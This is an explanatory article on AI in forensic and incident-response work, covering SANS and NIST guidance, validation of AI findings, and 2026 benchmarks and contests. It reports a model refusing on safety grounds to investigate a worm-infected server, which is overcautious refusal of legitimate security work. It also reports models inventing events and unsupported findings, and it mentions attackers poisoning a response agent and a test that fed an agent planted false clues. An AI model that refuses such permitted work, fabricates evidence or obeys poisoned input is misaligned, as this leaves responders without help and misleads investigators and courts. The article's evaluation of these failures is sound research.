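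At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, an attacker logs in with an accounts clerk's password. The monitoring software under Detect produces 300 alerts in a few minutes. Nelson and colleagues expect such volumes and recommend software that reduces them to a number people can review. An LLM could combine the alerts into a short summary: the login came from an unfamiliar country, and the account has since reached 40 machines. The responder on duty checks both statements against the logs and declares an incident. Bromiley told Help Net Security that many practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that a threat is real.

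Respond begins with the most urgent action. The responder isolates the clerk's laptop from the network but leaves it switched on, and disables her account. Deciding whether to take the order server offline before the attacker reaches it is harder. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and learning more about the attacker. Some organisations divert an attacker into a closed-off system to gather evidence. But the attacker may use the extra time to break into other machines, so the team should ask its legal department first.

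The team also has to search the remaining machines, find out how the attacker got the password and notify everyone the law requires it to. An LLM could draft the notice, but someone would need to check it closely, because the company could not easily take back a false statement about whose data the attacker copied.

Recovery takes the company two weeks. Staff check the backups for signs of compromise, restore essential services first and watch the restored systems for trouble. AI could help examine the backups, but if it mistakes a compromised backup for a clean one, the company may restore the attacker's access along with its own files. By this point, a person has time to check the AI's results.

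### When AI acts on its own

In the example, AI summarised alerts while a person isolated the laptop. A wrong summary does harm only if someone relies on it. If the LLM had described the clerk's login as a routine backup and the responder had closed the alert, the attacker could have carried on for the rest of the night, but someone could still have found the mistake by checking the logs. When an agent isolates a server or disables an account by itself, the action takes effect before anyone has reviewed the reasons for it.

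Incident response used automatic actions before LLM agents. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software quarantine malware or move a compromised computer to an isolated network, and they recommend that responders also be able to choose such actions manually. A company can test fixed rules beforehand, but an LLM agent may react differently to the same alerts at different times.

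Barnhart's rule against using AI where nobody can undo the result suits an examiner with a copy of a drive, because waiting does little harm. During an attack, the damage from waiting may also be permanent. The company can reconnect a laptop that it isolated by mistake, but it can't get stolen files back. A responder therefore has to weigh the harm a wrong action could do against the harm of waiting.

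Let p be the probability that an alert is real. W is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and D is the extra damage if the company waits for a person to check a real one. On average, acting at once costs (1 − p) × W and waiting costs p × D. Acting at once is cheaper when

p > W / (W + D)

Suppose that a 20-minute wait for a human check costs the parts company $50,000 on average if the attack is real. With invented costs for three actions, the formula gives these thresholds:

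| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Acting at once is cheaper if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office laptop | $200 | 0.4% |
| Disable an administrator's account | $5,000 | 9% |
| Take the order server offline | $100,000 | 67% |

On these figures, the company should let software isolate a laptop on slight suspicion, even though nearly all the alarms will be false. At the 0.4% threshold, it would isolate about 250 harmless laptops for every compromised one. But the formula doesn't account for annoyed staff demanding that someone turn the system off, so in practice the company would want a higher threshold, though still a low one.

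Shutting down the order server requires much stronger evidence. The *ai incident response playbook*, an article by the consultancy RockCyber, cites research suggesting that a fully automated system needs about 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical assets by mistake. Under the formula, that threshold makes sense if a wrong shutdown costs 99 times as much as the delay, or nearly $5 million in this example. That threshold may be right for a hospital's main systems but far too strict for an office laptop.

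The calculation assumes that the person who checks gets the answer right and that the tool's confidence score matches its accuracy, but either assumption could be wrong. If a tool reports 90% confidence but is right only half the time, it will take the order server offline when it should have waited.

An agent with this much power is also worth attacking. Barnhart warned on the podcast, with incident response particularly in mind, that organisations now rely on AI so heavily that it has become attackers' main target. An attacker who poisoned the company's agent could make it ignore the stolen account or disconnect the order server.

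SANS's principle that a human remains the final authority at every phase could mean that someone must approve each action before the agent takes it, or that people set the agent's limits in advance and can reverse what it does. Which one is meant is unclear from SANS's descriptions of the guide. Prior approval would almost always come too late against an attacker who moves on in 27 seconds.

### When the same data goes to court

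One incident can involve both incident response and forensics, so people may not know which guide to follow. Suppose the parts company accuses the clerk of selling her password and fires her. She says someone stole it and sues. An examiner then has to follow the stricter guide while working with whatever the responders left behind.

Isolating the laptop could have stopped the attack. If the responder then left it running and copied its working memory, the copy might show a malicious program that captured the clerk's password. An AI agent could also have stopped the attack by restarting the laptop and deleting the program, but that might have destroyed this evidence, which was the clerk's best defence.

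Nelson and colleagues accept that responders may not use formal chain-of-custody procedures in every incident, since most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution. They still count the data as evidence, and they recommend protecting the records of what responders did and considering the possibility of prosecution when deciding what to keep. During an incident, however, nobody knows whether it will end in court. The Mondaq article on readiness adds that a faster incident affects what an organisation can document and how it later explains its decisions to regulators and insurers. Responders may not face close scrutiny until a year after the attack.

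A more permissive guide is therefore easier to justify for AI's conclusions than for actions that change data. If an LLM names the wrong laptop as the first one compromised, an examiner can ignore its answer and return to the logs, unless an agent has deleted them. Responders can accept a rough answer from AI, but they should be stricter about letting it alter a machine that may later be needed as evidence. Where possible, they should copy the memory and logs first, or choose an action such as isolation that leaves them in place. Sometimes there won't be time, and the company will have to give up evidence to stop the attack. A record of the agent's commands would at least let an examiner explain what is missing.

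SANS Institute describes Protocol SIFT as an experimental aid for trained responders, in which AI arranges the steps and deterministic tools produce all the analytical output. SANS would require formal validation only if Protocol SIFT were used in court, so the same tool can face different requirements depending on its use.

SANS has also promoted the opposite view. In a webcast notice, SANS Institute argues that the traditional separation of forensics from incident response "no longer fits the scale or speed of modern attacks", and recommends platforms that combine the two. This argument is mainly about tools. A shared platform that made a sound copy of a machine before isolating it would remove much of the conflict over evidence. An examiner would still have to check the platform's findings more thoroughly than a responder who needs to act within minutes, so the two groups could share a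 platform but follow separate AI rules.

### NIST's draft advice on AI for defence

NIST is also writing guidance on AI, organised by the same six functions. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The advice on defence is the part that overlaps with SANS's incident response guide.

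The draft encourages the use of AI agents to automate collaborative incident response tasks, according to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary. It also highlights the need for human oversight to maintain regulatory and legal compliance, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. SANS wants oversight for a somewhat different reason, which is to have a person establish whether the AI is right. A manager who approves an agent's decisions without reading the logs might satisfy a compliance rule, but would not have checked whether those decisions were right.

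The NIST draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in the CSF, which helps an organisation plan what to work on first. A responder deciding whether to let an agent isolate a server needs advice more like SANS's risk ratings. An organisation could use both documents without contradiction.

NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, after the comment period closed on 30 January. It held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still offered the December 2025 draft and listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name reflects the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" for AI.

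MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update SP 800-61. Participants at the workshop that informed the plan warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react. But the update is meant for incidents in which someone attacks an AI system or the system causes harm, so it may not cover when responders can let AI act on its own.

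## What does it take to validate an AI finding?

SANS's forensic guide never allows AI to validate a finding, whatever confidence level the software reports. SANS's article in The Hacker News compares a high-confidence output to a third grader's insistence that the homework is finished, which a parent still has to check.

The article describes practitioner forums where someone runs a file through a detector and people treat its "AI-generated" result as the finding. SANS considers any result unreliable if the tool doesn't show its reasoning. That goes a little far, since an unexplained result may still be correct, but an examiner has nothing to check it against.

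A source is more useful than an explanation, because an LLM can produce plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Sleuth Kit Labs' *DFIR+AI Primer* describes a conversation with Claude about shortcut files that contained the computer name "co1bld". Claude said that this was a standard name on Microsoft's internal build machines and that the files were therefore not suspicious. When asked for a reference, Claude replied that it had no reliable one. Sleuth Kit Labs found none either, and its software still flags such files.

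### From a statement to a finding

Suppose a company in New York suspects an employee of hiding payments, and an AI tool searches a copy of her laptop. The tool reports that she opened a web page about deleting audit logs at 21:14 on 3 March 2026. It cites Chrome's history database as the source and gives a confidence score of 97%.

The examiner first checks that the source the AI tool cited exists. For example, Chrome keeps its browsing history in a file called "History", which any SQLite reader can open, according to SANS's *Google Chrome Forensics*. If the tool cited a page visit that the file doesn't record, the citation is false.

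A model can report the right facts but cite the wrong evidence for them. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 2,192 records from a public set of Android data and asked each for a report with references. All three reports included all 27 facts the researchers were looking for. But Gemini gave valid citations in 168 of the 189 places that needed one, Qwen in 145 of 189 and Llama in none of 135. The models were small or older, and each wrote only one report on this data, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models make citation errors. Das and colleagues also point out that an invalid citation may refer to real evidence by the wrong identifier. The examiner should therefore look for the right record before rejecting the statement.

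If the record exists, the examiner reads it directly instead of relying on the AI tool's summary. Chrome stores the address in one table and the time of each visit in another, so the examiner has to match the two. The time, 13417046040000000, is the number of microseconds since the start of 1601 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It converts to 21:14 UTC, or 16:14 in New York. The AI tool found the right record but misread it, and the visit took place during office hours, when a colleague might have been using the laptop.

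Ordinary software makes such mistakes too. At Casey Anthony's 2011 trial in Florida for the murder of her daughter, prosecutors said someone had visited a web page about chloroform 84 times. Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial* traces that number to a 2009 report made with a program called CacheBack. It conflicted with a 2008 report from another program, NetAnalysis, on the same recovered Firefox history. CacheBack's designer, John Bradley, later concluded there had been only one visit, according to ABA Journal's *Expert*. He says he told the prosecutor and the sheriff's police about the error, but nobody told the jurors.

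A second method can expose an error like this. *Six Steps To Successful Mobile Validation* (Mahalik, Hyde and colleagues, 2021) recommends processing essential evidence with more than one tool and tracing it back to its source file. (Barnhart then published as Mahalik.) The paper also suggests comparing the evidence with outside records, such as a phone company's call records or CCTV. Not every case needs all this work, and the paper recommends matching the effort to the stakes.

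Two tools may agree because they share a mistake. In *An abstract model for digital forensic analysis tools*, Hargreaves, Nelson and Casey (2024) warn that both may depend on the same wrong assumptions or even the same code. In the New York case, the company's network logs would be a better check than another program that reads Chrome's database, because Chrome did not create the logs.

Suppose the logs show no request for the page from her laptop. Magnet Forensics' *Digital Forensics* explains that Chrome can copy browsing history between devices, so a page on the list may never have been open on this computer. Another table in the database records whether a visit was local, synced from another device or imported from another browser.

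The examiner can test this by signing a spare laptop and phone into one account, opening the page on the phone and checking what appears on the laptop. The test should use the same version of Chrome. If the resulting record looks like the one in the case, the visit could have come from the employee's phone. The test can't prove that it did, but the examiner can no longer say that the employee opened the page on her laptop. Even with the time corrected, the AI tool would have misinterpreted a genuine record.

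### The note on the phone

Barnhart's arson case involved this third kind of error. The note containing the children's obituary existed, and the tools read its creation date correctly, but the investigators wanted to use that date to show when the suspect wrote the text.

Barnhart told Digital Forensics Now that she recreated the data. She made a note in 2025, let the test run into 2026 and checked the dates again. The podcast's machine-made transcript garbles the result, but she clearly concluded that the creation date could not show what the note had originally said. She also could not recover the earlier versions, because investigators had copied the device about 32 days after the last change, too late for her to trace the edits in the database's log of recent changes.

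More tools would not have helped, because each would have shown the same date beside the same text. Barnhart's test ruled out an inference from the date, but it didn't establish when the woman wrote the obituary. Barnhart told the investigators to look for other evidence of planning, such as an accelerant.

### Testing a tool and checking its output

SANS uses "validation" to mean confirming a finding, but other organisations use it to mean testing a tool or method. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, *Method validation in digital forensics (accessible)*, defines it as providing objective evidence that a method is fit for a specific purpose. The guidance also uses "verification", which can mean checking that a method validated elsewhere works in one's own laboratory. Barnhart's interviewers used a third set of definitions, in which examiners validate tools and verify outputs. In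 a presentation, NIST (2018) noted "lots of confusion" over the two words and said its own programme just used "tool testing".

Tool validation shows how a program performs on data whose contents the tester already knows, while checking an output shows whether one particular answer is right. A laboratory needs both, because a program that passed every test may still fail on an unusual laptop. Tool validation can also reveal data that a program misses. According to the UK guidance, missing data is the most likely source of misleading results in many forensic applications and may include evidence of innocence.

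Suppose a laboratory builds a test disk with 500 known web visits, some of them synced from a phone. If a deterministic tool labels synced visits as local, it will repeat the mistake on every run, so even one synced visit on the disk could reveal the fault. Most errors in digital forensic tools are systematic in this way, according to an industry standard cited by Hargreaves and colleagues. The laboratory can rely on its results until something changes. When the developer releases a new version, the UK guidance calls for a risk assessment and usually a test of the changes.

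An LLM might label the visits correctly in the test and incorrectly later. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a software verification tool, describes three causes of such variation: repeated runs of the same model, changes of model version, and changes in the wording of a question. A laboratory can keep using one version if the provider allows it. According to the survey, sensitivity to wording is the hardest to control.

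To reduce variation between runs, developers usually set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. They may also fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these settings don't guarantee identical output. One reason is that computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change as a result.

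A laboratory can still validate an LLM as a tool, but it has to measure how often the model errs over many runs and prompt wordings. The UK guidance suggests blind trials for methods that depend on a person's interpretation, and a laboratory could put an LLM through similar trials. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested, used in the same way on the same kind of data. It could help the laboratory decide whether to use the model, but an examiner would still have to check each answer that matters.

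When interviewers asked whether anyone could validate an LLM as a tool, Barnhart said she didn't know. She advised treating AI as the lowest-ranking person in the organisation, who needs constant training and supervision. She had also raised the same problem inside SANS about Protocol SIFT, its experimental agent. When colleagues told her that it was built on established forensic programs, she asked which versions they were, who had validated them and who was validating the output.

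### What a confidence score can prove

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 1,000 face matches with a score of 90%, about 900 should be correct. An examiner can use calibrated scores to estimate how many errors to expect and to check the least certain matches first, but the scores don't show which 100 or so of the 1,000 matches are wrong.

A system can also be well calibrated overall but unreliable for the kind of evidence in a particular case. Suppose five-sixths of its 90% scores are for clear photographs, where it is right 98% of the time, and one-sixth are for blurred video stills, where it is right half the time. It is then right 90% of the time on average, but an examiner who gets a 90% score for a blurred still has only a 50% chance of a correct result.

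Small chances of error add up when a conclusion depends on many results being correct. If a timeline has 20 entries, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole timeline is correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

It also matters what the score refers to. Software might read the creation date of the phone note correctly and assign that reading 99% confidence, but this would have no bearing on when the woman wrote the obituary. An LLM that writes "I am 95% sure" poses a further problem because it generates the number as part of its answer. Nobody knows whether such numbers are calibrated until someone compares many of them with known answers.

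### Checking a sample

When AI has sorted thousands of files, an examiner may want to check only some of them. Suppose it has sorted 20,000 and the examiner checks 300 at random without finding an error. If the true error rate is p, the probability of a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The examiner can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, which allows for about 200 errors among the 20,000 files. There may be far fewer, or none, but a system that had made 100 errors would still produce a clean sample about 22% of the time. Reducing the upper bound to 0.1%, or 20 errors, would take a clean sample of about 3,000 files.

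Even a very low error rate can hide a serious failure. If only 20 of the 20,000 files are relevant and the AI marks every file irrelevant, its error rate is only 0.1%, but it has missed all the relevant evidence. A random sample of 300 files would contain none of those 20 about 74% of the time.

A sample also can't validate a particular file that the examiner wants to use in court, but the examiner can check that file individually.

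### Asking a second model

Another shortcut is to ask two models the same questions and accept whatever they agree on. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions about 20,000 files. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they share a weakness, both could be wrong as often as 5% of the time. The middle row of the table assumes that the second model errs on 40% of the files that the first gets wrong.

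| How the models' errors are related | Files both get wrong | Files they disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 1,900 |
| Partly shared | 400 | 1,200 |
| Entirely shared | 1,000 | 0 |

In this example, the most errors go unnoticed when the two models agree completely, even though that result looks the most reassuring. A laboratory can't tell from the agreement alone which row of the table describes its models. It would have to test both models on files with known answers, and the result might not apply to a different kind of evidence.

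Two models are likely to make some of the same errors. Sleuth Kit Labs warns that they may have the same gaps in their knowledge, or may both have learned something false from the internet. They may also receive the same faulty input. If a program converts a time incorrectly before either model receives it, both will probably repeat the wrong time. *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners*, from Sleuth Kit Labs, describes a similar problem with one entry in the company's competition for uses of AI in investigations. The entrants checked the AI's answers against a data file, but the answers and the file came from the same forensic product.

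SANS is right, then, not to count agreement between models as validation in forensic work, since any number of models could agree on the creation date of the phone note. Barnhart gave a similar reason on the podcast when discussing ordinary software. She has seen products from Magnet, Cellebrite and Oxygen all agree because they read the same data, even though the data did not show how the record came about.

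But the table also supports using cross-checks to find errors rather than to certify answers. If the two models' errors are independent, the 1,900 disagreements include 950 of the first model's 1,000 mistakes, while a random sample of 1,900 files would include only about 95. If the errors are partly shared, the 1,200 disagreements include 600 of its mistakes, compared with about 60 in a random sample of that size. In both cases, examiners would find about ten times as many mistakes by reading the disagreements as by reading the same number of random files, but they would miss 50 mistakes in the first case and 400 in the second.

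*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool that uses disagreement this way. It can run several models on the same system and show an engineer where they differ, instead of averaging their answers. This seems compatible with SANS's ban, as long as a person investigates the differences and doesn't count the files on which the models agree as validated.

Some automated checks need only ordinary software, not a second model. It can look up every record that an AI report cites and flag the ones that don't exist. It can do this for all 20,000 files rather than a sample, and it gives the same result every time. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, propose a related system that attaches a fixed identifier to each artifact, which makes an AI finding easier to trace. A lookup would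 have caught a false citation in the New York case, but not the visit synced from a phone, because that record was real.

### Sorting AI use by data operation

SANS rates the use of AI by stage of an investigation. Sleuth Kit Labs sorts the possible uses of AI into nine operations, based on what the AI did to the data. The company sells forensic software with AI features, so it has an interest in a scheme that allows AI in many places. It had not formally documented the scheme when it published its comparison with SANS. The checks below apply the company's idea to the New York case.

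| Operation | Example | What to check if AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copy the History file | Whether the copy is complete and exact |
| Parse | Turn the database into a readable list | Addresses and times against the raw records |
| Normalise | Label an entry as a page visit | Whether the record really means that |
| Enrich | Add that the website is known for fraud | The source of the added information |
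| Score | Mark the visit as relevant | The reasons, and a sample of the entries marked irrelevant |
| Display or publish | Put the visit in a timeline | Each line against the finding behind it |
| Query | Find every visit on 3 March | Whether the search covered the right records and time zone |
| Co-pilot | Answer a question about what she read | Each fact in the answer, and how the AI obtained it |
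| Validate | Double-check the finding | SANS requires a person to do this |

This makes it easier to see where an error began. In another competition entry, Google's Gemini treated "DC" as short for domain controller, a server that manages logins on a Windows network, when it referred to the recycle bin in Windows XP. The entrant caught the mistake, but someone who only checked that "DC" appeared in the data would have missed it.

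The drone entry went wrong at the parsing stage. According to Sleuth Kit Labs, the entrant gave Claude four files from a NIST set of drone data, although the drone had more than 80 relevant ones. Claude worked out a format for the files and wrote a program to read them. The resulting flight path placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz, where NIST had not flown it, and Claude attributed other errors to GPS jamming. Checking the map against the program's coordinates would not have revealed the error, because the coordinates were wrong.

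Claude later succeeded with the full data set, but that is one result on data with a known origin. In a real case, the examiner might not know where the drone had been. They could fly the same model of drone over a known route and check whether the program recovered that route, much as Barnhart made her own note.

A program like this can be deterministic even though the AI that wrote it is not. A laboratory can test it like any other tool, though testing may take much longer than writing it. Sleuth Kit Labs' *DFIR+AI* describes a disk-copying feature that Claude reported complete within 30 minutes, but that the company spent many more days testing and fixing. It recommends AI for unknown file formats, where no tested program exists, and established tools for common ones. Sleuth Kit Labs' *AI in DFIR 101*, like Barnhart, advises against using AI for collection.

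The scheme works only if the examiner knows which operations the AI carried out. The competition's judges often couldn't tell whether a result came from the AI or from the forensic program underneath it. An agent makes this harder because it may download an unfamiliar tool or write a new one without being told to. The third-place entry in SANS's own agent competition links each finding to the exact command that produced it, which would let an examiner see what to check.

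Sleuth Kit Labs would let a second LLM review a low-severity security alert, but in a criminal case it wants a person to verify every item in the final result. SANS's forensic guide doesn't make this exception for minor cases. The Sleuth Kit Labs rule suits a responder with hundreds of alerts to clear, as long as nobody later uses an alert that no person checked as evidence against an employee.

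## How accurate is AI at forensic and incident response work?

How much checking AI needs depends on how often it is wrong and on the kind of mistake it makes. It can miss evidence or report something the evidence does not support. AI made many mistakes of both kinds in tests published in 2026. The tests also found that it is better at locating relevant evidence than at stating exactly what that evidence proves.

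A model can know a lot about forensics and still investigate badly. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIR-Bench* that DFIR-Metric, a 2025 benchmark, uses quiz questions and hacking puzzles, which test what a model knows rather than whether it can conduct an investigation. In *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS research paper on AI agents in forensic triage, Blackard (2026) similarly criticises many products for summarising an alert or offering a single set of observations, when an investigation usually takes more. Blackard considers the usefulness of LLMs in this work still uncertain.

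Newer benchmarks come closer to real work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), for example, has 229 investigative questions about 25 simulated incidents, plus 135 alerts that a model must classify as real or false.

### ChatGPT against human investigators

*AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology. One test used copies of the working memory of 20 computers, ten infected and ten clean. The prompt was simply to analyse them as a forensic investigator with Volatility, a standard memory-analysis program. ChatGPT produced a 15-page report that flagged several harmless processes as malicious. A human analyst told the harmless processes from the malware by checking file hashes against databases of known malware and looking at which program had started each process.

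In another test, ChatGPT had to reconstruct a user's activity from incomplete Android memory. It invented events to fill the gaps, whereas the human investigator marked them as gaps. It also named an attacker based on a forged email header and accepted a deepfake video as authentic.

These tests are useful examples of what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. The description of the memory test omits the version of ChatGPT and the number of clean computers ChatGPT misjudged. ChatGPT worked from a basic prompt, while the humans followed established procedures with several tools. Researchers from the same laboratory judged the results. Asking ChatGPT for an attacker's identity when the header cannot establish it also invites a guess, although an examiner under pressure might ask the same question.

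### Sorting real attacks from false alarms

Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) tested their own incident response agent on 794 alerts, 475 from attacks and 319 from harmless activity. They replayed 129 patterns from past incidents in test cloud accounts and used an LLM to create variations, which security engineers reviewed. They describe the agent's LLM only as a frontier model, so it is hard to tell how dated the result is.

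The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. This comparison is only rough, because the human figures come from operational data on people who were working under time pressure and did not see the same 794 alerts.

An agent with these error rates is most useful for filtering out harmless alerts. If 50 of a company's 1,000 alerts were real attacks, the agent would dismiss about 700 alerts, including one or two real attacks. It would label the other 300 as attacks, but only about one in six would be real. A responder would have far fewer alerts to read, but would still need to check the ones the agent labeled as attacks.

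The available evidence also limits what an agent can do. For alerts about malicious files, the agent dismissed only 47.8% of the false alarms. It worked from a log of actions in the cloud account, which does not record what a program does inside a machine, so a person with the same log would have had the same problem.

Some models avoid missing attacks by never ruling a case harmless. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini was the best model at detecting malicious cases but classified every harmless one as uncertain, so a person would have had to review them all. The test covered only one attack scenario.

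### Evidence that agents miss

After recognising an attack such as credential theft, a responder still needs to find out which accounts the attacker entered and which files they copied. Begimher and colleagues had security engineers list the findings of this kind that a thorough investigation should produce. The agent made an average of 5.67 of these findings per attack, which the paper reports as 41.9% of those listed.

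The true share may be lower. The overall figure of 41.9% equals the highest of the results for the four types of attack, which go as low as 18.0%, so it should be smaller. Weighting the four results by their number of cases gives about 34%. The paper also reports that the agent made at least five of these findings in 68.4% of attacks but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. Whether the overall share is 41.9% or 34%, the agent missed more than half of the deeper evidence in attacks that it almost always recognised.

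In *SecRespond* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested this weakness more directly. They broke into ten cloud servers, copied each disk, and gave the copies to 23 models along with the alerts from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attack actions had triggered an alert, and the rest had left traces only on the disk. Each model had to report what had happened and write a repair plan.

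The researchers scored the reports against 280 checkpoints. On each, a model could earn up to three points for finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause, and up to two more for a correct and complete repair. Three LLMs did the grading, and their scores closely matched those of a security expert who graded a sample without seeing theirs. The table shows seven of the 23 models.

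| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

No model found and fixed everything on any of the servers. The models tended to follow the alerts and rarely searched the rest of the disk. They were best at detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, with an average score of 75.4%. They averaged 58.8% at detecting persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker back in after a restart or a clean-up, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls the malware every night. If the parts company missed one of these after its ransomware attack, it could spend two weeks restoring its systems and then lose them again.

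The models' repair plans usually began well but omitted later steps. For example, a plan would include ending a malicious process but leave out changing the leaked passwords or checking that the business's own services still worked.

A conventional scanner that Wang and colleagues ran on the same disks scored 43.6% on malicious files, processes and addresses and only 2.1% on persistence mechanisms. An organisation that relies on such a scanner could find much more with an LLM agent, even one that misses a fifth of what it should detect.

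Claude Opus 4.7 refused, on safety grounds, to investigate a server infected by a worm. Its scores cover only nine servers, so its average doesn't reflect this failure. A responder with no other model would have got no help with that attack.

### Claims that the evidence does not support

The SecRespond checkpoints mostly reward models for finding real problems, so they are a weak test of how often models invent them. Das and colleagues, whose Android reports included every key fact, also checked the other statements in those reports. Across two phones and three models, they assessed 595 factual statements and found 28% unsupported or contradicted by the evidence. The rate was 21% for Qwen3-235B, 27% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 41% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

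Only four of the 595 statements contradicted the evidence. Another 163 lacked sufficient support, so some of them could still be true. The overall rate also includes a second phone that was a deliberate trap, because the researchers had decided in advance that nothing in its data counted as a reportable finding. The models still made 48 factual statements about it, 39 of them unsupported or contradicted. On the first phone alone, the rate was 23%.

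People found these judgements hard as well. Two rounds of human assessment agreed on 81% of the statements before the researchers settled the rest.

A model can also give the right answer without having the evidence for it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this on logs left by AI agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number printed on it. Its notes cited "in-3" as the source. The log showed the number on the bill, but without a table linking "in-3" to the bill, an investigator could not establish which record the agent had cited.

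In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on a missing table of this kind, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 21. Of Sonnet's 26 answers, 22 matched the full records. A test that only compared answers with the truth would have counted those 22 guesses as correct, but an examiner who repeated one in court could not explain how the evidence established it.

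When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. An ordinary program that matched the records was right in all 64 cases, with or without the table, because it reported insufficient evidence whenever the link was missing. The researchers turned off both models' step-by-step reasoning and took one answer per case, so the models might do better in normal use. The logs came from AI agents, which the SANS guides do not cover as a subject of investigation. The same problem could occur with a phone or laptop if an export leaves out the record that connects two facts.

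### Protocol SIFT and the 14-minute demonstration

Protocol SIFT, the SANS Institute's experimental agent, runs the tools in the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of more than 200 forensic programs. Rob T. Lee built the first version over a weekend. SANS has it log every command so that the investigator who interprets the results can trace them to artifacts.

SANS Institute (2026) compared Lee's time of 14 minutes and 27 seconds with a week or longer, but *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, its page about the contest that followed, says the same work traditionally takes an analyst a day. The agent was about 166 times as fast if the work takes a 40-hour week, and about 33 times as fast if it takes an eight-hour day. SANS does not report timing a person on that drive.

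Neither figure includes the time a person needs to check the results. If the agent reports 30 findings and each takes ten minutes to check, that adds five hours. The whole job would then be about eight times as fast as work that takes a week, but only one and a half times as fast as work that takes a day. The demonstration did not measure missed evidence or false statements, and SANS admitted that Protocol SIFT hallucinates but did not give a rate.

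In *find-evil*, one contestant, vinayvobbili, blames the hallucinations on how the agent reads tool output. A forensic tool may return 50,000 lines of text, which the agent reads through to pick out suspicious items. It may then copy the address 185.220.101.5 as 185.220.101.50, or identify PowerShell, a standard part of Windows, as the malware. To address this, the developer had a deterministic program extract the addresses and made the agent compare its findings with that list.

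The developer ran the modified agent on SANS's example data from a compromised computer. The agent first concluded that the machine had no contact with an outside attacker, because the table of network connections listed only internal addresses. The extraction program then found an outside domain in the text of a PowerShell command. The traffic had passed through an internal proxy server, which hid its destination. The agent corrected its conclusion, and it did not attribute the intrusion to 14 other suspicious domains that came from spam email. This is the developer's account of their own entry, and it gives no error rates with or without the change.

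In the benchmarks, the AWS agent missed most of the deeper evidence, and the SecRespond models regularly overlooked silent traces. These results don't support the claim behind *witness*, another of the developer's tools, that forensic agents usually fail by inventing evidence rather than missing it. Invented evidence may seem more common because, as with the unopened laptop, nobody notices what an agent left out.

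### The Find Evil! contest

From April to June 2026, SANS ran Find Evil!, a public contest to build better agents on top of Protocol SIFT. According to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), 291 teams submitted working code and 123 entries reached judging. Ninety incident responders, including Barnhart, did 1,775 evaluations.

The judges ran the entries on case data and tried to make them alter the evidence. Before SANS named the winners, the judges reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the original artifacts. This was a much harder test than a stage demonstration, but the ranking does not include an error rate.

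The contestants built harnesses, which are code around a model that limits what the model can do and checks its work. The top three contestants tried to reduce errors in different ways.

Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no security background, built the winner, Mulder, to list the evidence, run the tools and put together an account of the attack. In a separate phase before writing the report, it looks for evidence against that account, tests other explanations and checks for tools it should have run but did not. Every finding must cite a tool run in the log, and the software rejects any that cite a run that never happened.

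Trinity Harrison, an incident responder who had little experience with AI, built TRUDI, which came second. The agent links each step of an attack to what made it possible. In one test, it received a briefing containing planted false clues. It searched for those clues, found none of them and rejected the briefing. An agent that accepted the briefing could have produced a convincing account of an event that never happened.

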